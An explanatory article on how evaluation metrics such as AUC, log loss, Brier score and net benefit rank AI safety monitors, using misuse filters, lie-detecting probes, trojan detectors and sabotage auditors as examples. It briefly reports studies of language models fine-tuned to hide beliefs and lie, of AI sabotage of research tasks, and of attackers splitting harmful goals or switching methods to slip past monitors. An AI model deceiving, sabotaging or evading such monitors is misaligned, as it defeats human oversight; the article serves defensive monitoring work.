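# How the choice of scoring rule shapes AI safety classifiers and monitors

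## What a safety monitor outputs and how it is scored

A safety classifier is a program that outputs a number for how likely a case is to be harmful. The case may be a prompt typed into a chatbot, the chatbot's answer, an action an AI agent is about to take, or a whole AI model. Engineers usually call a classifier a monitor when it watches a running AI system. Developers use classifiers to block requests for help with weapons, detect when a language model is lying, find models that someone has tampered with, and tell faked video from real footage.

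All of these programs make mistakes, so developers and contest organisers compare them by a summary number, or metric. Common metrics can rank the same two classifiers in opposite orders. Their rankings conflict most when harmful cases are rare, as in most live traffic. The choice of metric also affects what engineers and contest entrants build, since they work to improve whichever metric is used to judge their classifiers.

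### From a score to a flag

Misuse filters are probably the most widely deployed kind of safety monitor. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter that Anthropic built for its Claude models to detect conversations in which someone seeks help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A probe scores each exchange while the model is writing its answer. The probe is a very small classifier that reads the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. If the score is high enough, the exchange goes to a larger classifier that uses more compute, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

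Lie detectors score how likely it is that a language model believes the opposite of what it said. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tests four of them. One is another language model, which reads the transcript and rates from 0 to 10 how confident it is that the suspect model lied. Two are probes. The fourth asks the suspect model fifty unrelated yes-or-no questions and looks for signs of lying in how strongly it leans towards yes or no.

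For a backdoor detector, each case is an entire model. A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers a US government research programme in which competing teams wrote detectors that took in a model and returned the probability that it carried a trojan.

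A score has no effect until someone picks a threshold, the cut-off above which the system flags the case. People can pick one in many ways. The machine-learning library scikit-learn defaults to a probability of 0.5 for ordinary yes-or-no classification (*Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*). Cooney and colleagues used their own judgement to set the cut-off for their language-model judge, counting a grade of 8 or more as a lie. For their other detectors, they set the threshold so that each detector flagged 1% of Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers.

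Each threshold produces two rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Together they make up the monitor's operating point. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. Some monitors answer only yes or no, so they have a single operating point instead of a curve, and no threshold to adjust. For example, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini models whether a prompt was a cyberattack request and got a yes or no answer.

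The way the threshold is set can change a headline result. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a deception probe with a TPR of 96% or more at an FPR of 1%. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe and could match that figure only by copying a discrepancy in the released code. The method as described averages the scores of each answer's tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless answers exceed it. The code instead pooled the tokens of all the answers and set the threshold so that 1% of tokens exceeded it. With the threshold corrected, the TPR on one dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

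A correctly set threshold still produces different refusal rates on different traffic. Cunningham and colleagues tuned an earlier version of their filter to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's production traffic, it refused 0.038%. These are refusal rates rather than strict FPRs, because nobody had sorted the traffic into harmful and harmless. A refusal rate includes justified refusals as well as mistaken ones, so it approximates the FPR only where harmful cases are much rarer than refusals.

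The share of flags that are correct also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are harmful. Suppose a monitor has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. On a test set that is half harmful, about 99% of its flags are correct. With the same TPR and FPR, in a million live cases of which 1,000 are harmful, it raises 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. Anyone who looks only at the two rates from a balanced test set will badly underestimate the work of checking flags.

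### Calibration and discrimination

A monitor's scores can be good in two different ways. Discrimination is how well the scores separate harmful cases from harmless ones, whatever their numerical values. Calibration means that of the cases given probability *p*, a share *p* turn out to be harmful. A backdoor detector that gives 0.9 to every trojaned model and 0.8 to every clean one discriminates perfectly, but it is badly calibrated because it rates every clean model as probably trojaned. A forecaster who gives every case the base rate is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate at all.

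Calibration is easier to repair, since adjusting the scores without changing their order can fix it. But it is also easily lost when the share of harmful cases changes. A detector calibrated on a test set that is half harmful might give a case a 90% probability of being harmful. If the detector is moved to traffic where one case in 1,000 is harmful, and the cases are otherwise of the same kinds, the correct probability for that case drops to about 0.9%.

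The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC (also written AUROC or ROC-AUC), the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. It equals the area under the ROC curve. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. AUC needs no threshold, so it suits researchers who want to know whether a signal exists at all. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of how different kinds of lie show up inside language models, uses AUC as its main metric for that reason, but acknowledges that a deployed lie detector would need strict limits on its false positive rate.

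A detector's scores can help separate lies from honest answers and still be of little use at a particular threshold. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned models to hold a hidden belief and deny it when asked, then ran their detectors on the denials. The probe built to Goldowsky-Dill's recipe had a median AUC of 0.75, well above chance. Its median balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of harmless cases correctly left unflagged, was 0.52, where guessing gives 0.50. If the threshold still kept false alarms near 1%, that corresponds to catching about 5% of the lies. The probe ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but apparently few lies scored high enough to cross a strict threshold.

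### Training, selection and ranking

A metric can shape a monitor at three points. It can be the loss minimised in training, the score its builders use to choose between versions, or the score used to rank it against other monitors or justify its release. The metrics used at these points often differ.

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes for cyberattack requests on log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, averaged over cases. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the probe's parameters that reduce this loss. A count of wrong flags can't be used to choose those changes, because a small change in the parameters usually leaves every flag the same.

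They trained each design from 100 random starting points, then switched to a weighted error to choose between the resulting versions. They kept the version with the lowest weighted average of false-alarm and miss rates on a validation set. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. They used the same formula to choose the threshold and, on separate test data, to rank the finished designs.

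That ranking depends heavily on the weights. One probe missed 88% of the attacks planted in very long prompts but still ranked above a probe that missed none of them, with a weighted error of 3.53% against 4.50%. The second probe had flagged 6.5% of ordinary long prompts, which the formula penalizes more heavily than the missed attacks. An operator worried mainly about attacks buried in long documents might well prefer the second probe.

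Anthropic's filter was also trained, compared and justified for deployment using different metrics. Cunningham and colleagues trained its probe on a version of log loss that puts most weight on the points in a conversation where the probe is most confident of harm. They chose it because one flag cuts off the rest of the answer, so a single confident mistake in a harmless conversation matters a lot, while a harmless opening to a conversation that later turns bad should not count against the probe. They compared designs by how many recorded attacks got past each one at the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. Their case for deployment relies mainly on the 0.05% refusal rate on live traffic and the one serious hole that testers found in about 198,000 attempts.

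Some projects rely mostly on one metric. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) presents a backdoor detector that applies logistic regression, a method ordinarily fitted by minimizing log loss, to the weights of the suspect model. The paper also uses log loss to choose a key setting, with a random tenth of the training models held out in each of 30 rounds. It reports results in both log loss and AUC, following TrojAI's convention. TrojAI first ranked entrants by log loss and later by AUC.

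scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring*, a guide in the library's manual, recommends using one scoring function for both training and evaluation, chosen so that truthful probabilities score best on average. That advice applies to prediction, and the guide treats decision-making as a separate step with its own measures. A monitor has to do both, so training it on log loss and then judging its flags by their consequences is consistent with the guide. However, the probe with the best log loss is not guaranteed to produce the best flags.

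The last of the three points can matter a great deal. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up with the pace of development. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported the pause from an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Deciding whether a safeguard such as a misuse filter has kept up requires some measure of how well it works.

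### Two monitors and a million cases

Advice to developers tends to offer several metrics to choose from. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, lists F1, precision, recall and AUC as ways to weigh false positives against false negatives. Recall is another name for the TPR, precision is the share of flags that are correct, and F1 combines the two. An invented example shows how much a monitor's scores on these metrics can differ.

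Two hypothetical monitors score the same 1,000,000 cases, of which 1,000 are harmful and 999,000 harmless. Monitor A scores 600 of the harmful cases above every harmless one, but the scores of the other 400 are distributed exactly like those of harmless cases. A filter that recognises one family of attacks perfectly and cannot detect any others could produce this pattern. Monitor B spreads all 1,000 harmful cases evenly among the top-scoring 10% of harmless ones, as could a filter that gives a higher score to any conversation that touches on chemistry.

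Monitor A's AUC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, because 60% of harmful cases are clear and rank above every harmless case, while the other 40% are hidden and rank above a random harmless case half the time. Monitor B's AUC is 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95, because every harmful case ranks above the lower 90% of harmless cases and, on average, above half of the top 10%.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. Both it and log loss need probabilities, so we assume that both monitors are calibrated. Monitor A then gives probability 1 to each of its 600 clear cases and 400/999,400, about 0.04%, to each remaining case. Monitor B gives 1,000/100,900, about 0.99%, to each case in its suspicious group and 0 to each case outside it.

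With natural logarithms, Monitor A's 600 clear cases add nothing to its log loss. Each of its 400 hidden cases adds about 7.8, and each of the 999,000 harmless cases adds 0.0004, for a total near 3,530, or 0.0035 per case. For Monitor B, each harmful case adds about 4.6 and each of the 99,900 harmless cases in the suspicious group adds about 0.01, for a total near 5,610, or 0.0056 per case. As a check on numbers this small, the last column of the table shows the results for a "monitor" that outputs 0.1%, the base rate, for every case, with ties broken at random when it has to flag something.

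| Metric | What it measures | Monitor A | Monitor B | Always 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC (higher is better) | Chance that a random harmful case outscores a random harmless one | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR (higher is better) | Share of harmful cases caught at the price of 999 false alarms | 60% | 1% | 0.1% |
| TPR at 10% FPR (higher is better) | Share of harmful cases caught at the price of 99,900 false alarms | 64% | 100% | 10% |
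| Log loss (lower is better) | Average of minus the log of the probability given to what happened | 0.0035 | 0.0056 | 0.0079 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | Average squared gap between probability and outcome | 0.00040 | 0.00099 | 0.00100 |

Monitor B has a much higher AUC than Monitor A, because AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that flag a large part of the traffic. Monitor A does better on log loss and the Brier score, because it correctly identifies 600 harmful cases with certainty. Monitor B's Brier score is almost the same as that of the program that ignores its input. Which monitor detects more harm at a fixed FPR depends on the FPR chosen. Monitor A's ROC curve starts at a TPR of 60% and climbs slowly, while Monitor B's starts at zero and climbs steeply. They cross at an FPR of 6.25%, where each monitor catches 62.5% of the harm. At a default threshold of 0.5, Monitor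 A would flag its 600 clear cases with no false alarms, and Monitor B would flag nothing, because its highest probability is under 1%.

These figures are all calculated correctly, and they would still differ with more test data. Which monitor is better depends on how many false alarms an operator can investigate. An operator who can investigate about 1,000 catches 600 harmful cases with Monitor A and 10 with Monitor B. One who can investigate about 100,000 catches 640 with Monitor A and all 1,000 with Monitor B.

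## Start from the decision the monitor will serve

If an operator first decides what a flag will trigger and how bad each kind of mistake is, usually only one or two metrics still make sense. Medical statisticians have already worked through much of this, because doctors also have to use a probability to decide whether to operate or wait.

### What a flag sets off

In Anthropic's filter, the small probe can pass on 5.5% of traffic because a false alarm at that stage uses only a little computing time, whereas a false alarm from the whole system denies an honest user an answer. Although both stages look at the same conversations, a threshold that suits the probe would refuse far too many honest users if it were used for the final decision.

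When people review the flags, false alarms also use up their attention. *ScopeJudge* (2026) tests language models that check the actions of AI security-testing agents before the agents carry them out. A miss lets an agent act outside the agreed scope of its job. A false alarm sends a legitimate action to a human for approval, and too many of these risk "approval fatigue", where people stop reading the requests properly. The paper therefore recommends two operating points instead of the configuration with the best F1. One keeps recall high and is cheap to run, and the other raises recall as far as possible before precision collapses.

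A flag meant to stop harm also has to arrive in time. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, collected about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In the harmful ones, they marked the stretch from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of the harm. The median stretch was 10 messages when a user had split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, and two when the attack came from text the agent read, such as an email. Monitors that judged the agent's actions had AUCs of 0.95 and 0.99 on these attacks, respectively, but every monitor was poor at placing its first flag inside the marked stretch when the requests were split up. A late flag is still useful to an operator who reads logs the next morning, but if the operator wants to stop stolen data from leaving, the metric should count a late flag as a miss.

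Operators also need to decide what counts as one false alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false-alarm risk as the chance that a safe sequence sets off an alarm at any step, so a monitor has more chances to raise a false alarm on longer tasks.

Finally, flags may compete for reviewers' time. An automatic filter can treat each request on its own because it can refuse any number of them. But if a team can read only 200 transcripts a day, whether it reads a given one depends on how many others scored higher. In effect, the team reads the top K transcripts, where K is 200.

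### Putting a price on both mistakes

If cases don't compete, the right threshold depends only on the losses assigned to each outcome. Let a false alarm have a loss of c, a miss a loss of 1 − c, and a correct decision a loss of 0. We can scale the two error losses to sum to 1 because only their ratio affects the decision.

Suppose a case has probability p of being harmful. Flagging it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p)c. Leaving it alone is a mistake with probability p, so the expected cost of that is p(1 − c). Flagging is at least as cheap when

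(1 − p)c ≤ p(1 − c).

Cancelling −pc from both sides leaves c ≤ p, so the operator should flag every case whose probability of harm is at least c. This threshold is 0.5 only if the two mistakes are equally bad. If a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, c is 0.01, and the operator should flag any case with at least a 1% chance of being harmful.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces this cost model to a 1922 paper on weather warnings. Every warning costs C, whether or not the storm comes, and a storm without a warning costs L. Even a perfect forecaster pays C when there is a storm, so the avoidable cost of a miss is L − C. Dividing by L gives a cost of c = C/L for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss. Human review has the same structure, since reviewers spend time on harmful transcripts as well as harmless ones. If a review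 costs $20 and an undetected case does $2,000 of damage, c is 0.01.

It's easy to assign costs inconsistently. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) describes a dataset of German loan applicants that came with a table of costs: 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing a good customer, and 0 for any correct decision. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same cash flow whoever the applicant was, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. The table included the lost profit from refusing a good customer but left out the same profit when the bank made the loan. The values assigned to a monitor's four outcomes should all be measured from the same starting point.

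The rule also needs calibrated probabilities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Guidance often recommends more extensive surgery when that chance is at least 10%. Among 894 patients, ADNEX's estimates were too low, and 23% more women had cancer than it predicted. If a miss counts as much as nine false alarms, the rule gives a cut-off of 10% for a calibrated model, but the cut-off that minimised the weighted total of errors with ADNEX's estimates was 6%.

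Few people can state c directly. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) infers it from how many interventions a doctor would accept to find one real case. A doctor who wouldn't do more than 10 biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer has a threshold of 10%, which treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. A safety team could estimate c the same way, by asking how many transcripts it would be willing to read to find one real attack.

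The answers will vary. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40% for ADNEX. People would probably disagree far more about how bad it is to miss a request for help with a bioweapon, because any one miss is very unlikely to cause damage, but the damage could be enormous. A wide range is still useful if one monitor has a lower expected loss across all of it.

Developers who never discuss a price often set one anyway. If π is the base rate, the expected cost per case is

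c × (1 − π) × FPR + (1 − c) × π × (1 − TPR).

Kramár and colleagues' formula gives a weight of 50 to the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts and 5 to the miss rate. Because these weights apply to rates, they don't make one false alarm ten times as bad as one miss. Ordinary prompts vastly outnumber attacks, so a single false alarm changes its rate much less than a single miss does. Leaving aside the formula's third weight, for harmless security questions, one missed attack counts as much as about 100 false alarms if one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and about 10,000 if one in 100,000 is. The same weights can therefore imply very different trade-offs between misses and false alarms, depending on a base rate that isn't in the formula.

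### Net benefit

Medical researchers usually express these costs as net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t),

where TP and FP are the numbers of correct flags and false alarms among n cases, and t is the threshold, which equals c. Vickers and colleagues compare the last factor to an exchange rate. At a threshold of 10%, each false alarm cancels a ninth of a correct flag. A net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding seven real cases per 100 with no false alarms at all. At any given c, net benefit and expected cost always rank monitors in the same order.

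At the 10% threshold, ADNEX flagged 578 of the 894 women, 414 of them correctly, for a net benefit of (414 − 164/9)/894, or 0.44. Extensive surgery for every woman would have a net benefit of (434 − 460/9)/894, or 0.43, and extensive surgery for none would have zero. At this threshold, then, a model with an AUC of 0.91 improves on extensive surgery for everyone by the equivalent of only one or two correctly treated cancers per 100 patients. Treating everyone is hard to beat here because nearly half of these women had cancer. For most safety monitors, the default to compare against will be flagging nothing.

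A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, so people who disagree about c can each see which monitor is better for their own value of it. The curve also reveals bad calibration, which AUC does not. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a model's risk estimates by 10. The AUC stays the same, but a patient with a 40% risk of cancer now hears that the risk is 4% and skips the biopsy.

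### The price at which Monitor B wins

If the operator flags only Monitor A's 600 clear cases, it misses 400 harmful cases and raises no false alarms. If it flags Monitor B's whole suspicious group, it misses no harmful cases but raises 99,900 false alarms. Monitor B gives the lower loss when 99,900c is less than 400(1 − c). This is true when c is below about 0.004, or equivalently when a miss is more than about 250 times as bad as a false alarm. The table gives the total loss over the million cases, measured in false alarms, with each monitor at its best threshold.

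| Price of one miss | c | Cost with Monitor A | Cost with Monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms | 0.091 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 false alarms | 0.0099 | 40,000 | 99,900 |
| 250 false alarms | 0.0040 | 100,000 | 99,900 |
| 1,000 false alarms | 0.0010 | 400,000 | 99,900 |
| 5,000 false alarms | 0.0002 | 999,000 | 99,900 |

When a miss is only as bad as 10 false alarms, the operator should ignore Monitor B, because even the cases it rates most suspicious are harmless 99 times in 100. The loss of 10,000 comes from missing every harmful case. The best use of Monitor A is to flag all million cases if a miss is as bad as 5,000 false alarms, so the monitor is no longer needed.

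Net benefit leads to the same choice. If one miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, Monitor A's net benefit is equivalent to 600 correct flags per million cases and Monitor B's to about 900. If one miss is only as bad as 100 false alarms, Monitor A's net benefit is still 600, but Monitor B's falls to about one.

For an operator who knows c, neither Monitor B's higher AUC nor Monitor A's lower log loss is relevant. Monitor B would make a good first stage before an inexpensive second check, because a false alarm there does almost no harm. It would make a terrible filter for refusing requests outright, unless a miss would be very harmful.

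### Which metric fits which decision

Flores and colleagues sort metrics by two of the questions above: whether the number of flags is fixed, and whether the evaluator knows the threshold when choosing between models.

| | Each case on its own | Only the top K |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or K known | Net benefit; accuracy if c = 0.5 | Precision or recall among the top K |
| Threshold or K uncertain | Brier score, log loss | AUC-ROC, AUC-PR |

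AUC-PR is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. The Brier score and log loss are suitable when the threshold is uncertain, because each averages the cost over many values of c.

When K is fixed, the cost ratio doesn't affect which monitor is better. Suppose there are P harmful cases and TP of them are in a monitor's top K. The monitor then raises K − TP false alarms and misses P − TP cases, and the total cost simplifies to cK + (1 − c)P − TP. Only TP depends on the monitor. A team that reads a fixed number of transcripts can therefore compare monitors by counting the harmful cases in the top K, without deciding how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Monitor A is better by that count for any K up to about 63,000. The team's manager still needs c to decide how many reviewers to hire.

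Many safety monitors fall between the two columns. Pramod and colleagues set their thresholds using harmless transcripts alone, so that no more than 10% of those raise a flag. The number of flags still varies, but reviewers can plan for the average. This doesn't work if the scores are too coarse. One monitor they tried, which rated suspicion from 1 to 10, gave the top score to about a quarter of the harmless transcripts, so any threshold that flagged anything would exceed the 10% limit.

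The way the operator will set the threshold can matter as much as the costs. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018) compares a naive Bayes model with a decision tree, giving equal weight to every cost ratio. Naive Bayes had the better AUC (0.79 against 0.67), and the tree had the better Brier score (0.24 against 0.33). The tree had the lower expected loss when the threshold was fixed at 0.5 (0.375 against 0.510) and when it was set equal to c (0.231 against 0.328). But when the costs determined only what share of cases to flag, and the scores determined which ones, naive Bayes had the lower loss (0.188 against 0.248), because its scores ranked the cases well, though they were poor probabilities. An evaluator who looked only at the Brier score would have rejected naive Bayes, which had the lowest loss in the comparison when used this way.

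Flores and colleagues argue that most real decisions involve separate cases and an uncertain threshold, but that researchers mostly report metrics meant for other purposes. They used the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to review 2,610 papers from the 2024 conferences ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). Among papers with binary classifiers, 55.8% at ICML and 61.3% at FAccT reported accuracy, while 78.8% at CHIL reported AUC-ROC. Proper scoring rules, such as log loss and the Brier score, give forecasters the best expected score when they report their true beliefs. They appeared in fewer than 15% of papers, and in fewer than 5% at ICML.

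The counts for accuracy and AUC are probably about right, since a stronger model confirmed the pattern and people spot-checked a handful of papers. There is less evidence that most decisions involve separate cases. The stronger model's results suggested that they do, but the team left this out of its summary because the judgement required more complex reasoning. The top-K column may well matter more for monitors than for the classifiers in the survey, because none of the three conferences specialises in AI safety, where human review with limited staff is common.

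### From a balanced test set to rare harm

A monitor's precision follows from its TPR, its FPR and the base rate:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

The odds that a flag is correct equal the odds that a random case is harmful, multiplied by TPR/FPR. At a base rate of 1%, the odds that a random case is harmful are 1 to 99, so a monitor's TPR must be 99 times its FPR for half of its flags to be correct.

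A test set with a high share of sabotage can hide how many flags would be false if sabotage were rare. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports how human auditors judged 55 sabotaged research assignments and 49 benign ones. At a 50% threshold, they flagged 30 sabotaged assignments and 17 benign ones, so 64% of their flags were correct. If 1% of assignments were sabotaged, the same rates would produce about 55 correct flags and 3,435 false ones per 10,000 assignments, so only 1.6% of flags would be correct. Auditors who knew that sabotage was rare might flag less often. A stricter threshold doesn't clearly help. At 90%, the auditors flagged two sabotaged assignments and no benign ones, but with only 49 benign assignments, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 6%.

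Catching more harm can lower precision. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests language models that look for false citations in papers. If 2% of citations are false, about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 are false alarms. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the false citations, but their precision was even lower, under 3%, because they also flagged so many good ones.

*HALLMARK* also points out that a ranking of tools by precision is the same at every base rate, since it depends only on TPR/FPR. Rankings by accuracy, F1 or total cost can change with the base rate. On a balanced test set, misses weigh heavily in those measures, which can favour a detector that flags freely. When harm is rare, that detector's false alarms dominate the same measures. *HALLMARK*'s point is therefore compatible with *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, which found that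 a base rate of 1% reverses the practical reading of its benchmark results. At that rate, one detector's precision is 0.57 and that of an ensemble of detectors is 0.13, because the ensemble's FPR is 9.4 times as high.

A new base rate also changes which scores an operator should flag. Elkan derives the correction, which in its simplest form multiplies the detector's odds of harm by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old ones. If a detector calibrated on a half-harmful test set moves to traffic where one case in 1,000 is harmful, an operator who wants to flag anything with at least a 1% chance of harm has to set the cut-off at about 91%. A cut-off of 1% would flag cases with a real chance of harm as low as about one in 100,000.

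### When attackers respond

Elkan's correction works only if the base rate is all that changes, so harmful and harmless cases must each look the way they did before. Flores and colleagues assume that even the base rate stays fixed, and leave changes after deployment to future work. They also assume that the operator reads scores as probabilities and sets the threshold at c. All of these assumptions are harder to meet in safety work.

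People who get a refusal can rephrase and try again. If they learn what the monitor misses, more harmful cases will get low scores, and adjusting for the base rate won't fix that. Suppose half of the attackers whom Monitor A recognises switch to a method it can't detect. It now misses 700 cases instead of 400, and Monitor B becomes the better choice once a miss is as bad as about 143 false alarms, down from 250. If they all switch, Monitor A is worthless. Pramod and colleagues similarly expect benchmark results to overestimate real safety, because real attackers can always come up with attacks that aren't in the test set. A filter may also change the base rate of harmful requests, because some attackers will give up and others will send the same request repeatedly.

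When a language-model judge grades from 1 to 10, a grade of 8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of harm. To convert grades into probabilities, an operator needs labelled cases from live traffic, and there may be too few confirmed attacks to do this well.

Using a single c also means treating every miss as equally bad. Elkan notes that a bank that approves a fraudulent card payment loses the amount of that payment, so its loss varies from case to case. The damage from misuse varies at least as much. A request for help with a nerve agent warrants a flag at a far lower probability of malice than a request for help with a phishing email. An operator who can estimate the damage in each case should flag when the probability of harm times the damage is at least the cost of a flag. Accounting for these differences in damage won't improve a monitor's score on any metric in the two-by-two scheme unless the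 evaluator weights cases by how much damage they could do.

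## Log loss and the Brier score: rewarding accurate probabilities

An operator who hasn't settled on a threshold, or who expects to change it, needs probabilities that hold up at any threshold. Log loss and the Brier score grade the probability itself. If a monitor gives a case probability q of being harmful, the penalties are:

| | Case turns out harmful | Case turns out harmless |
|---|---|---|
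| Brier score | (1 − q)² | q² |
| Log loss | −ln q | −ln(1 − q) |

The monitor's score is its average penalty over all cases. If it forecasts a 0.2 probability of harm and the case is harmless, the penalty is 0.04 under the Brier score and 0.22 under log loss. If the case is harmful, the penalties are 0.64 and 1.61, respectively.

### Why honest forecasts score best

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters who believe that an event has probability p can't expect a better score by reporting a different number. It is strictly proper if any other number would give them a worse expected score. In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) wanted strictly proper scoring for tests, so that students would get the best expected score if and only if they reported how sure they really were of each answer.

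Under the Brier score, someone who believes p and reports q expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p. Any other report raises the expected loss by the square of its distance from p.

Under log loss, the expected penalty is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it. The expected penalty is therefore lowest at q = p, which makes log loss strictly proper too.

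Absolute error looks just as natural, but it is not proper. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q,

which is a straight line in q. If p is below 0.5 the line slopes upwards and the best report is 0, however close p is to 0.5. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives the example of someone reaching blindly into an urn for one of three balls, coloured red, green and blue. Someone who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 has a total absolute error of 4/3, whichever ball comes out. Someone who gives every colour a probability of 0 has a total error of 1.

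Monitor B, the rare-harm monitor from the earlier example, gives a calibrated probability of 0.99% to each case in its suspicious group. Its mean absolute error is 0.00198. If its builders changed every output to 0, the error would fall to 0.00100, but the monitor would be useless. Absolute error does correspond to one odd way of making decisions, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show, in which the operator picks thresholds at random without considering how bad each kind of error would be.

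Propriety concerns only expected scores, so worse forecasts can still score better by luck on a small test set. When only the top score wins a prize, honest reporting may no longer be the best strategy.

### A score as an average over thresholds

Both rules can also be interpreted as the loss that results from decisions. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) credits this result to Shuford and colleagues and to the statistician L. J. Savage, and its most general form to M. J. Schervish. The proof for these two rules takes only a few lines.

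Take one case with forecast q, and an operator who flags it if q is at least c. As before, a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. If the case is harmless, the operator pays c at every threshold up to q and nothing above it. If it is harmful, the operator pays 1 − c at every threshold above q. Adding up these costs over all thresholds, with equal weight on each, gives

harmless: ∫₀^q c dc = q²/2

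harmful: ∫_q^1 (1 − c) dc = (1 − q)²/2.

These are the Brier penalties, halved. The Brier score is therefore twice the average cost to an operator for whom every c between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If each threshold instead gets a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), the sums become

harmless: ∫₀^q dc/(1 − c) = −ln(1 − q)

harmful: ∫_q^1 dc/c = −ln q,

which is log loss.

This also shows why both rules are proper. At any one threshold, an honest probability leads to the decision with the lower expected loss, so it also minimizes expected loss averaged over thresholds. A score based on a single threshold is proper but not strictly proper because, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out, it can't distinguish between two forecasts on the same side of the threshold. When every threshold has some weight, any forecast that differs from the honest probability increases the expected loss.

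Levinstein interprets the weight on a threshold as the chance of facing a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the stakes of that decision. So choosing between the two rules means guessing what the forecasts will be used for. The Brier score gives thresholds below 1% only 1% of its weight. Log loss weights a threshold of 0.1% about 250 times as heavily as a threshold of 50%. It gives equal weight to each tenfold increase in how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, such as from 10 times as bad to 100 times, or from 100 to 1,000.

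This matters a lot when harm is rare. For the program that gives every case the base rate of 0.1% as its probability of harm, thresholds above 10% account for 81% of the Brier score but only 29% of log loss.

It also explains Monitor B's odd scores. Monitor B never gives a probability above 0.99%. If c is higher than that, its operator flags nothing, as would an operator using the constant forecast, so both incur the same loss. Monitor B can only help at thresholds below 0.99%, which have less than 1% of the Brier score's weight. It improves on the constant forecast's Brier score by 0.9% (0.000990 against 0.000999) and on its log loss by 29% (0.0056 against 0.0079).

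Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, warns against concluding that a model is useless because its Brier score is close to that of a constant forecast, which gives every case the average risk. Even a model that predicted every patient's true risk would score about the same as the constant forecast if the true risks were all close to the average. He also advises against comparing Brier scores between datasets. The constant forecast scores 0.25 on a test set where half the cases are harmful and 0.001 where one in 1,000 is, so a monitor that scores 0.001 could be excellent on the first set but no better than the constant forecast on the second. Reporting the percentage improvement over a constant forecast on the same data reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since some datasets are harder than others with the same base rate.

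### Splitting the score into calibration and discrimination

Both rules reward calibration and discrimination together, and it is possible to separate the two. Sort the cases into groups that received the same forecast. Let group k contain a share w of all cases, with forecast q and an observed share r of harmful cases, and let π be the base rate. Then

Brier score = π(1 − π) − Σ w(r − π)² + Σ w(q − r)²,

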